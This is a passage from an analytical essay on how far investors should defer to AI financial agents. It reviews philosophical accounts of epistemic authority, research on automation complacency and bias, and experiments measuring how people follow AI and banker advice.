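Lange rejects the view because he thinks the standard objections are stronger when the authority is an AI. Human experts miss things too, but an AI with a long record of success and no visible reasoning encourages users to assume it has already taken into account whatever they know. Anna, for example, might assume her agent has already allowed for the roof.

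People also find it harder to get away from a bad source when software selects what they see, and Lange thinks AI systems show few of the signs, such as hesitation or incoherence, that help people recognise an unreliable expert. Finally, a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis no longer has reasons for her conclusion. This point applies more to image classifiers than to chatbots, which readily offer reasons, although a fluent explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

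Lange proposes a total evidence view, in which the AI's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. He turns it into a rule. The user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
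- The user has reasons of her own that the system has plausibly not considered.

Otherwise, she defers.

That last clause removes much of the difference between Lange and his opponents. Grundmann also exempts questions outside the expert's field and evidence the expert hasn't seen, and he lets a layperson take account of disagreement among experts. He has no separate exemption for recurring errors but hardly needs one, because an adviser whose record has become poor no longer counts as an expert.

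When none of the four conditions holds, Lange's user accepts the AI's answer, as a preemptionist would. His definition of total evidence suggests that she should still be less confident if her own reasons point the other way, but his rule covers only whether to believe a claim or its opposite. It also doesn't specify how strong her new reasons must be. The investor's judgement, right 60% of the time, might meet the fourth condition if she formed it from facts the adviser never saw, but the adviser's answer would still be more likely to be right.

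Lange also claims that his view protects people's skills, because users have to stay alert for the four conditions. But requiring users to stay alert doesn't ensure that they will. If the conditions seldom arise, investors end up in the position that worried Woods, receiving answers without the practice they need to judge them. Experiments on automation have repeatedly tested how well people keep checking automated systems.

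His view differs more from preemptionism when he applies it to existing products. He thinks few current systems meet the standard for an authority, which includes sustained accuracy in their field and some way for users to tell when they should stop deferring. Anna would then have no general duty to defer to her agent, and could treat its advice like a tip from a well-read friend.

### A tool or an authority

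*Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2026) argues that medical AI should be one of the tools doctors use, alongside the stethoscope. It borrows from the philosopher Dylan Popowicz the idea that doctors have authority because they have mastered a method of inquiry. Medicine tries to find out why something is so as well as whether it is so. Machine learning finds correlations in large amounts of data, and the paper argues that this does not give it authority within a practice that looks for causes.

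Doctors don't always know the causes either. London points out that lithium works as a mood stabiliser for reasons that remain obscure. One reply is that medicine keeps trying to fill such gaps, for instance through randomised trials, while a data-driven system relies only on the correlation.

An investor may care less than a doctor about why a forecast works, but the reason matters when conditions change. A model that has learned that bonds tend to rise when shares fall will mislead an investor in a year when both fall. It is hard to tell when to stop relying on the pattern without knowing why it held.

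Calling an agent a tool doesn't settle how much to rely on it, since people defer completely to calculators. People who make this argument also assume that a trained professional is using the tool. According to *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, most authors expect doctors to keep their epistemic authority and remain responsible for the consequences even if they delegate clinical tasks to AI. A private investor who connects an agent to her account has no such professional between her and the agent. If the agent is only a tool, she has to supply the expertise herself, and many people want an agent because they lack that expertise.

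### Facts and ends

A recommendation to sell $12,000 of shares depends on facts such as the fund's fees, the tax on the sale and the chance of a 30% fall. It also depends on what Anna wants the money for and how much loss she is willing to accept. An agent could become an authority on the facts by being right more often than she is. She can check fees and tax quickly, but it may take decades to find out whether the agent judges the risk of a crash well.

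It is hard to say what would count as a track record in judging people's goals. An agent could be right 80% of the time about whether people should retire early only if something besides their own wishes made early retirement right or wrong for them. Grundmann accepts a similar limit on experts. A doctor who has studied a patient's brain scan can't overrule the patient's report of being in pain, because the patient has a way of knowing about the pain that the doctor lacks. Popowicz likewise treats the choice of treatment as a question of value that needs the patient's contribution, and thinks the doctor's job is to help the patient see what would count as a good reason.

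Even if there are objective facts about what is good for a person, and a wise adviser could know them better than she does, Raz attached a second condition to legitimate authority. Acting for the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. Calculating a tax bill easily meets this condition, but deciding how to spend one's retirement mostly doesn't. Anna could still sensibly let someone else choose between two dates that she likes equally.

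The amount of loss a person will accept depends partly on a forecast of their own behaviour. Anna may believe that she could sit through a 30% fall, while an agent with access to her order history can see that she sold after a fall of 10%. Introspection is a better guide to present pain than to behaviour in a future crash, so the agent may predict what she will do better than she can. But the forecast doesn't determine what she should do, because she could either hold fewer shares or keep them and make it harder for herself to sell.

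An agent can keep its forecasts separate from an investor's preferences. It can report how much she would lose if shares fell 30%, with and without rebalancing, include the tax on selling shares to rebalance, and ask which option she prefers. If it only recommends holding 60% in shares, it has combined a forecast with an assumption about what she wants, and she may defer to it on both because she trusts the forecast.

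The best case for giving an agent authority over ends comes from Zagzebski's second test. With the agent's help, Anna might arrive at a goal that she still accepts after careful reflection, whereas a goal she chose alone would not have survived it. Such Socratic help would be valuable, but it depends on her continuing to reflect and having more to draw on than what the agent has told her. After eight years of reports that treat 60% as the sensible figure, she may sincerely agree with it, and neither she nor anyone else could easily tell whether the agent had understood her wishes or formed them.

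## Complacency, automation bias and the cost of checking

Anyone who defers to an adviser still has to notice when the adviser is wrong. Psychologists have studied how well people monitor automated systems for decades, mostly in aviation, and they distinguish two kinds of failure: complacency and automation bias.

Suppose Anna gets a notice of every trade her agent makes. After two months of reading each one and finding nothing wrong, she begins to dismiss them unread. This is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant. Now suppose she reads every notice, including one about a $3,000 transfer to her bank account. Two weeks later her bank statement shows no such deposit, but she trusts the notice over the statement and decides that the bank must have made a mistake. This is automation bias, which means using an automated cue in place of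 seeking and weighing other evidence.

Researchers also sort the resulting errors by what the person does. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. Suppose Anna has asked the agent to warn her when shares pass 65% of her savings. If the warning never comes, she may not notice that her account page shows 70%. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong prompt, as when the agent tells Anna that shares have reached 70% and she sells $12,000 of them, although her account page shows 60%. Unread notices mostly lead to omissions, but automation bias can lead to either error.

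*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of recent experiments, reports that the literature is divided on whether complacency and automation bias are distinct, and uses the two terms interchangeably. The distinction matters in practice for an investor, because a reminder to open her notices would help Anna if she is complacent but do nothing if she is biased.

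### Two experiments on monitoring

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

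After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant routines were poor, so a good record can't fully explain the difference. A system that behaves the same way all the time may give its user little reason to check it again. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

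Anna is more like the busy participants than those with a single task, because an agent is partly meant to free her for other things. But she reads a notice now and then, whereas they watched a display continuously, so the 20 minutes can't be converted into a number of weeks or trades.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers "flew" a basic simulator using instruments alone, and the other half also had a computer that prompted them. The researchers told everyone that the instruments were always right, and told those with the computer that it was highly reliable but could fail.

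*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the same experiment in more detail. Each student faced 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone, and had to press the right button for each. The computer gave no prompt for six events and a wrong prompt for another six. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts (65%), even though the instruments contradicted them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

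The experiment is famous for these failure rates, but its total scores give a different impression. The figures below for the 12 failures are the difference between the other two rows.

| Events | Number | Correct with the computer | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer worked | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Computer failed | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Over the whole experiment, the students with the computer did better than those without it by five events in 100. Skitka and colleagues wrote that the students without the computer outperformed those with it, which is true of the 12 events on which the computer failed. The comparison on those events also favours the unaided group, because they received no wrong prompts to follow. A student who always followed the computer without checking the instruments would have scored 88 out of 100.

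That strongly favours deference, provided all errors are equally serious. If one of the 12 failures represents an engine fire or the sale of Anna's whole portfolio, five extra routine successes don't make up for it. The students could also have done better than 88 by using both sources, because the instruments were in front of them and always right.

When Skitka asked the students how reliable the computer was, they estimated about 82% on average, but the true figure was 94%. They underrated the computer and still relied on it, so exaggerated faith in machines doesn't explain their errors. The students also didn't visibly use the attention they saved. They steered no better than the unaided group and found the experiment just as difficult.

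Professional pilots made similar errors. In a simulated flight described by Aviation Today, the warning system displayed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine because of the message, then said in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. So Anna may sincerely believe that she would always compare a notice with her bank statement, and still not do it when one arrives.

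Skitka suggested several reasons to the magazine. People take mental short cuts, and they make less effort in a group, which they may think includes the computer. They also feel less responsible for a shared task and tend to obey authority figures, which may include the computer. This last reason seems to resemble the deference that Zagzebski defends, but the pilots would fail her test of conscientious judgement because their questionnaire answers contradicted what they had done.

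### Attention, practice and Bainbridge's ironies

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey drew on these studies to propose a common explanation based on attention. Complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's limited attention. The manual tasks need some of it immediately, while the automated task appears to be taking care of itself. They argue that automation bias depends partly on similar processes. Someone can have a bank statement open and give it too little attention to take in what it shows. The strength of the effect depends on the person, the situation and the automation, which also influence one another over time.

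Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. This suggests that investors may not learn to supervise their agents just by using them, since skipping a check usually does no harm. If Anna's agent is right 99 times in 100, then 99 of every 100 checks she skips would have found no error, and each time she learns that she can skip the next. She saves a few minutes at once, but may not see the harm from a missed error for years.

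The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine does it properly. Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She also argued that if a computer decides faster than people can, or by weighing more information, the operator can't follow its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable.

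When an agent reads 200 company reports before buying a share for Anna, she won't read them herself to check its work. She can see whether it bought a sensible quantity at the market price, but she can't judge whether it chose the right company, which is why she delegated that choice.

Bainbridge argued that the most reliable automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice in dealing with failure. If a broker improves its agent from one error in 100 trades to one in 1,000, its customers benefit, but they will be less ready to deal with an error when it comes.

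### How much checking would be right

In *Complacency*, the aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes the engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who objected in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argued that missing a failure doesn't by itself prove complacency. A pilot with other work to do can't stare at one gauge, and if he can look at it once a minute at most, some failures will come and go between looks. To show that he was complacent, an investigator must establish how often he should have looked and show that he looked less often.

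*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes such a standard for a flight simulation like the one Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. When applied to data from an earlier experiment, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty than necessary. This supports the charge of complacency in at least one case. The model's best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but that can't be true of every task. Checking takes an investor's time and helps only if there is an error to find, so her best strategy has to depend on the error rate.

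A simple rule for her is to check a trade when

error rate × loss × chance of catching the error > cost of checking.

The left side is the average amount that a check saves, assuming Anna can completely undo any error she catches. Suppose a check takes her five minutes, which she values at $2.50, and would catch 70% of errors. If the agent gets one trade in 100 wrong and an error would cost her $300, a check saves 0.01 × $300 × 0.7 = $2.10 on average, which is less than the $2.50 her time is worth, so she is better off not checking. Other cases are shown below.

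| Error rate | Loss from an error | Chance of catching it | Average saving | Worth $2.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $300 | 70% | $2.10 | No |
| 1% | $2,000 | 70% | $14.00 | Yes |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | 70% | $1.40 | No |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | 70% | $14.00 | Yes |
| 1% | $2,000 | 10% | $2.00 | No |

If the agent's error rate is 1%, Anna should check any trade that could cost her more than about $357. At 0.1%, the threshold rises to about $3,570. Part of what looks like complacency is therefore a sensible response to a better agent, and Anna may be managing her time well when she ignores notices of small trades. A better agent can also make it rational to let $2,000 errors go unnoticed.

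In the last row, the agent is no better than before, but Anna has become worse at recognising its mistakes. The row illustrates Woods's point that it takes expertise to filter a machine's answers. At an error rate of 1%, a person who would spot only one error in ten has reason to check only if the trade could cost her more than $2,500. The chance of catching an error also depends on its kind. A purchase of 1,000 shares instead of 100 is easy to see. If the agent has misjudged how much risk suits her, she will learn almost nothing from five minutes with the trade notice, and her catch rate may be close to zero. She would need a longer check of a different kind, perhaps a conversation with someone who knows her plans.

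All this assumes that she knows the agent's error rate, which she normally doesn't. Not knowing is a reason to check more. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the agent errs in 1% of trades and in 0.1%. The average is 0.55%, so a check on a trade that could lose her $2,000 is worth $7.70, mostly because of the 1% possibility.

Clean results should reassure her, but only slowly. If the agent had a 1% error rate, she would still find no errors in 100 checks about half the time. If she starts out undecided between the two rates, she needs about 370 clean checks in a row before another check is no longer worth making. At one trade a week, that takes seven years. If the broker replaces the model in the third year, much of the evidence she has collected no longer applies.

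Anna is likely to stop checking long before that. Two months of clean notices feel like a good record, although they cover only eight or nine trades. Once she stops, she no longer learns how often the agent is wrong, and only a loss large enough to notice will correct her estimate. She can avoid this by checking a few trades at random, including small ones that the rule would let her ignore, because each check also helps her estimate the agent's error rate.

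Moray and Inagaki were right to demand a standard, but the students in the flight simulator fell short of this one. Glancing at a gauge took them very little effort, the gauges were always right, and glancing less often didn't improve their steering.

### Cognitive surrender

Unlike an automated cockpit aid, which issues a short prompt, a chatbot gives a fluent answer with reasons, and the user can question it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people handle such answers when they are wrong, in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. They call the result "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keep reasoning about the whole.

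The participants solved seven puzzles of a type that invites a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, and 238 could use ChatGPT, which appeared beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification each time.

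In Shaw and Nave's study, people working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. These averages include the many times people didn't consult the chatbot. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

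The second experiment added a 30-second limit, which lowered accuracy for everyone. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure got 71.3% right when it was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong. On a puzzle that participants had to answer without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Compared with these baselines, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by about 39 points with the limit and 33 without it. A wrong one lowered accuracy by about 21 points with the limit and 27 without it. The drop was smaller under time pressure because people in a hurry already made more mistakes on their own. Anna might be under similar time pressure in a falling market.

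In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and also followed more of its correct ones. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent automation bias, but this result shows that people can become more discriminating when they are paid for accuracy and quickly learn of their mistakes. Because participants received the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which caused the improvement.

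However, the improvement is smaller than it looks. Each participant also answered one puzzle without the chatbot, and on that puzzle money and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Participants given money and feedback resisted bad advice more often, but it lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with about 12 points for the control group, because they would have solved more of the puzzles by themselves.

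"Surrender" may not be the right word. Shaw and Nave infer it from the answers people gave. They count participants who consult the chatbot and give its wrong answer as having surrendered, and those who reject its wrong answer and get the puzzle right as having offloaded. By this measure, people surrendered 73% of the time when they consulted a chatbot that was wrong. But the wrong answers were ones that people find tempting anyway, and participants working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some who "surrendered" would have given the same answer without help, and others may have read the chatbot's justification carefully and found it convincing. The fall in accuracy is better evidence because it measures the effect of the chatbot's errors.

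Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal, for example in assessing risks. Their data support this. When the chatbot gave correct and wrong answers equally often, people who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for those without it. If they had behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's record, it would have needed to be right only 36% of the time for them to match the people without it. As in the flight simulator, following a flawed source was better on average than doing without it, but did the most harm when the source failed.

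### From puzzles to savings

It is hard to say whether investors would defer more or less than these participants did. A puzzle has one correct answer, which people can confirm with a little arithmetic. If they accept wrong answers there, they will probably also accept a poor choice of shares, which they can't check that way. Feedback is also worse in finance. The participants who learned to reject bad answers found out immediately that they had been wrong, whereas an investor may hold an unsuitable fund for ten years before finding out, and a good result may be luck.

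However, very little was at stake in the experiment. Someone who copies an answer when 20 cents depends on it may check more carefully before moving $12,000. The participants also had only one session with the chatbot, which gave them no time to learn its weaknesses. Shaw and Nave list financial apps among the settings that researchers should study next. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than people would knowingly accept from an agent. A more accurate agent would mislead Anna less often, but if consistently reliable performance makes people less attentive, as it seemed to in the simulators, she would also be less prepared for its mistakes.

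Studies of people using AI at work fill part of the gap. Romeo and Conti collected 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants, in fields such as healthcare, law and public administration. They found that automation bias varies with professional expertise, knowledge of AI and how much effort checking takes. Their search required terms such as "automation bias" or "over-reliance", so the collection is better suited to explaining the bias than to estimating how common it is. The search also required the word "professional", so the collection is less informative about amateurs, including investors with nobody to review their decisions.

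Romeo and Conti also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found automation bias even in people with only one task to do. People with nothing else to do monitored well in the simulator, probably because the check was easier. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the harder it is to verify that a system is working correctly, the more likely people are to trust it too much. Anyone can see a light on a panel, but judging whether 60% in shares is too much for a woman of 52 takes knowledge and concentration. Clearing her diary for the afternoon would help Anna concentrate, but it would not give her the knowledge.

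Romeo and Conti found that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Technical explanations can overwhelm people, and very simple ones can reassure them too easily, especially if they have little experience or know little about AI. Romeo and Conti favour explanations that prompt users to verify something for themselves. If Anna's agent writes that it sold shares "to keep your risk in line with your goals", it gives her a reason but nothing she could look up.

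## How far people follow financial advice from AI

Each puzzle in Shaw and Nave's experiments had one right answer, so participants either accepted or rejected the chatbot's answer. An investor can also follow advice partway. If a chatbot tells Anna to move $12,000 from shares to bonds, she can move $6,000.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice measure partial following with a ratio, the weight of advice:

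weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer).

Suppose a saver plans to keep 40% of her money in shares, an AI recommends 70%, and she settles on 55%. She has moved 15 of the 30 percentage points between her plan and the recommendation, so the weight she gave the advice is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it in full.

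This weight alone can't show overreliance, which means acting on advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. The saver's weight is 0.5 whether 40% or 70% was best for her. In the first case, the AI's advice moved her 15 points away from the best choice. In the second, she stopped 15 points short of it.

The right weight depends on how accurate the saver and the AI are. Suppose there is a best share for her, and her own estimates typically miss it by 20 points (a standard deviation). If her errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to aim too high or too low, the most accurate mixture gives the AI a weight of

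her error² ÷ (her error² + the AI's error²).

The table compares that weight with a fixed weight of 0.5.

| AI's typical error | Best weight | Her error at the best weight | Her error at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.8 | 8.9 points | 11.2 points |
| 20 points | 0.5 | 14.1 points | 14.1 points |
| 40 points | 0.2 | 17.9 points | 22.4 points |

A saver who moves halfway from her own figure to the most accurate AI's does slightly worse than if she had copied the AI's figure. If she does the same with the least accurate AI, she does worse than if she had never asked it.

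Real cases are harder to assess because the best share depends partly on how much loss the saver is willing to accept, and there may be no correct answer to that question against which to measure the AI's accuracy. The ratio also doesn't show how she reached 55%. She may have weighed the reasons on each side or simply taken the midpoint. If she already planned to hold 70%, the ratio can't be calculated because the formula divides by zero, even though the advice may have made her more certain.

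### Pension savers and two models

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, who choose the investments in their workplace pensions and bear the risk. Each participant divided a pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns, volatility and risk grades. They then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their choices. The balance was hypothetical, but a simulation based on each final portfolio determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won, about $22 at the time.

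The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two recommendations, each produced by an OpenAI model from the same product table. GPT-4 Turbo recommended putting 60% of the money into high-risk products, while GPT-4o recommended 20%. Participants knew only that an AI had produced the recommendation. Everyone in a group saw the same one, so it could not account for anyone's age, debts or tolerance for risk.

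Choi and colleagues then measured how much of the difference between the two recommendations reached people's final portfolios. The share would be 100% if everyone had copied the advice and zero if everyone had ignored it. They found 37%, with a margin of error from 30% to 43%. People who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up with 13.7 percentage points more in high-risk products than people who saw the cautious one. On a pension of $100,000, that is a difference of $13,700 caused by which model gave the advice.

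The aggressive recommendation raised the expected annual return of people's portfolios by 1.2 percentage points and their volatility by 2.1 points. It made no detectable difference to the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's return above that of a safe investment by its volatility, so people could expect higher returns only because they took more risk. It is unclear which recommendation was more efficient. The cautious one has the higher Sharpe ratio if the products' returns are unrelated, but the aggressive one does if the returns have a modest tendency to rise and fall together.

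Most participants followed the advice partway. After seeing it, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. The average weight of advice, in a version of the measure adapted to eleven products, was 0.51 among those who revised and 0.41 across all 400 participants. By the researchers' measure, close to half of the average revision was unrelated to the recommendation.

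Choi and colleagues conclude that people combine AI advice with their own judgement. This fits earlier research on human advisers, in which people usually moved towards the advice but gave too much weight to their own first opinion. However, the whole survey took about 20 minutes, so a participant's "own judgement" was a portfolio they had chosen shortly before from a table of unfamiliar products. Some people may have kept half of it because they were attached to their first guess.

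The effect on risk is more troubling, because the two groups ended up with different levels of volatility. A saver who knew how much risk she wanted could have used either recommendation to pick better products at that level of risk, which would have left the groups with similar volatility. A participant who was unsure about risk might understandably have treated the AI's portfolio as evidence of what a sensible person would hold, but she would have drawn a different conclusion from the same facts if she had seen the other model's portfolio.

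Half of the participants also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. Among them, portfolios differed by about 41% as much as the recommendations did, compared with 32% among those who saw only numbers. This gap could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since the published margins of error are compatible with anything from a slight reduction to an increase of about 20 points.

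A low weight of advice wasn't a sign of good judgement either. When the researchers asked participants to compare their first portfolio with the AI's, 27% believed that their own offered both a higher return and a lower risk. Only 3% were right. Those who were wrong moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They revised their portfolios just as much, but more of their changes were unrelated to the advice. The researchers asked the question after participants had made their decisions, so some may have rated their first portfolio highly because they had already chosen to keep it.

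The experiment took place in spring 2024, and both models are now old. Newer models may give better advice or agree with each other more often. Participants also received advice only once, so the results don't show what happens when a saver consults the same AI for years.

### A banker's name on the advice

Investors may respond to the source of advice as well as its content. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* at a large German savings bank that was considering personal loans as a new investment for its customers. In these loans, the customer lends money to a stranger and earns interest unless the borrower defaults.

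In one study, researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict defaults from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. Its predictions were right about 73% of the time. Then 27 advisers at a bank each assessed ten loans, saw the network's risk ratings, and gave final recommendations. They agreed with the network in 70% of cases, and there was no detectable difference in accuracy between their recommendations and the network's.

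In autumn 2021, research assistants approached customers in two bank branches and gave each €100 to invest, or not, in each of ten loans. The customers decided once without advice and once with it, and at least one in ten received the real outcome of one of their decisions. The analysis covers 130 people. Some read that their advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. A further group received the same advice as those told about the banker and the AI, but read only that it came from a banker.

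Customers followed the advice more often when a banker had worked with the AI. On the four loans for which both sets of advice were identical, their final decisions matched the advice 79% of the time, compared with 68% when it came from the AI alone. These percentages include people who had agreed with the advice from the start, so they aren't weights of advice, which don't suit a choice between investing and not investing because it has no halfway point. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for customers' first decisions and other differences, Yang and colleagues estimated the banker's effect at 15.5 percentage points. The effect was 21 points for riskier loans, but they found no reliable effect for safer ones. Customers who read about a banker alone followed the advice about as often as those who read about a banker and an AI, so they probably weren't drawn by the idea of two advisers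 checking each other.

The researchers then ran an online experiment to find out why the banker mattered. They gave everyone the same advice and said it was right about 70% of the time, whoever had produced it. Among the 87 people analysed, those who read about a banker still followed the advice more often, by about 7 points. Before learning who would advise them, participants had guessed that bankers were right less than 70% of the time, so they had no obvious reason to think a banker made the advice better. Their guesses about accuracy did not explain the gap either. However, among people who felt unsure of their decisions, the banker's involvement was associated with higher "emotional trust", a feeling of comfort in relying on the adviser, and people who felt more of this trust followed the advice more. Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker reassured customers rather than signalling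 quality.

The evidence that emotion explains the effect is weaker than the evidence that beliefs about accuracy don't. The researchers asked about trust after people had made their decisions, and following an adviser may itself lead people to report warmer feelings. The sample was also small, and the researchers dropped an ambiguous question from each of their two trust scales. But whatever the reason, customers gave the advice more weight because of a feature that hadn't improved it.

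Both sets of advice were right on seven of the ten loans. Customers who were told that a banker had worked with the AI had payoffs about 45% higher than those advised by the AI alone, with a margin of error from roughly 10% to 90%. Yang and colleagues warn that the same reassurance would have cost customers money if the advice had been poor.

Wording can make advice more persuasive even when no real banker gives it. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote the same facts, figures and recommendation in three styles: neutral and analytical like an AI, structured like a certified financial planner, and chatty like an online forum. They asked 285 American adults questions about advice for people in invented financial situations, such as whether they would feel comfortable following it. Some participants saw a correct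 label for the source, some saw a false one and some saw none.

Participants preferred the planner's style to the AI's on nine of ten ratings, including comfort with following the advice, where the difference was 0.23 standard deviations. They preferred it on eight of ten even without labels. Correct labels changed little, but in an exploratory comparison, people rated the quality of AI-style advice about half a standard deviation higher when it was falsely labelled as the planner's than when it had no label.

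These differences are modest, and the ratings concern what people think they would do. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) appears to analyse the same participants. In that paper, style, label and type of decision together explained at most 15% of the variation in people's ratings of quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice. Still, a company can have its chatbot write like a certified planner at almost no cost, and Anna might find the advice more convincing without learning anything more about whether to sell her shares.

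### Aversion and appreciation

The bank's customers behaved as research on algorithm aversion would predict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015 for people's tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on human judgement, even when the algorithm performs better. They found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, where people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's.

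Both findings could be correct, because the experiments put people in different situations. Someone who has never seen an algorithm fail has less reason to avoid it than someone who has just watched it make an error. Earlier work summarised by Yang and colleagues also found that people trust algorithms less for subjective tasks, when much is at stake, or when an algorithm seems to threaten their authority to decide. In a later study cited by Choi and colleagues, Dietvorst's group found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output even slightly. The Korean savers had that freedom, which may be one reason so few of them ignored the advice.

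The same person can follow an AI's financial advice in one case and reject it in another. Anna might accept an AI's tax calculation without checking it, resist its advice on when to retire, and stop using it after one bad trade that she would have forgiven in a human adviser.

Another possible explanation is that people hardly adjust the weight they give to an algorithm. Choi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, which found that people combine their own forecasts with an algorithm's but adjust the weights only slightly according to which is more informative. A saver who always moves halfway towards an AI's advice gives every AI a weight of 0.5. She looks averse to the most accurate AI in the table above, which should get a weight of 0.8, and too trusting of the least accurate one, which should get 0.2.

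People treat identical advice differently when a banker's name is on it, but the debate over algorithm aversion and appreciation doesn't settle how much they over-rely on AI. Studies of aversion measure whether people prefer a human source to an algorithm, and a customer who prefers her banker to an AI can still rely too much on both.

### What following the advice would do

People who follow good advice only partly lose some of its benefit. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, estimated what would happen if people followed an AI's advice completely. They had 1,000 American adults describe their finances to a chatbot in their own words and ask for advice on spending and investing. They kept 952 responses, used them as prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and simulated 1,000 lives from the age of 22.

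For each year of a simulated life, the researchers drew a prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment, and replaced its figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 gave advice, and another model converted it into amounts to spend, save and invest. Random events such as pay rises, job losses and market returns then determined the person's finances at the start of the next year.

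This advice would improve on what most respondents do now. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, while many real respondents of all ages had little saved. Nearly all the simulated people also owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and held a smaller proportion in shares as they aged beyond 45. The researchers got similar results from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

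The advice was weaker on details. It relied on round numbers and rules of thumb, and it had people cut spending sharply after losing a job even when they had enough savings to avoid that. It also let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them, which is how Anna's 60/40 split became 70/30. When the researchers wrote a fuller prompt that mentioned lifetime planning, the spending advice improved, but the model still did little rebalancing, so Anna would probably have to ask about it herself.

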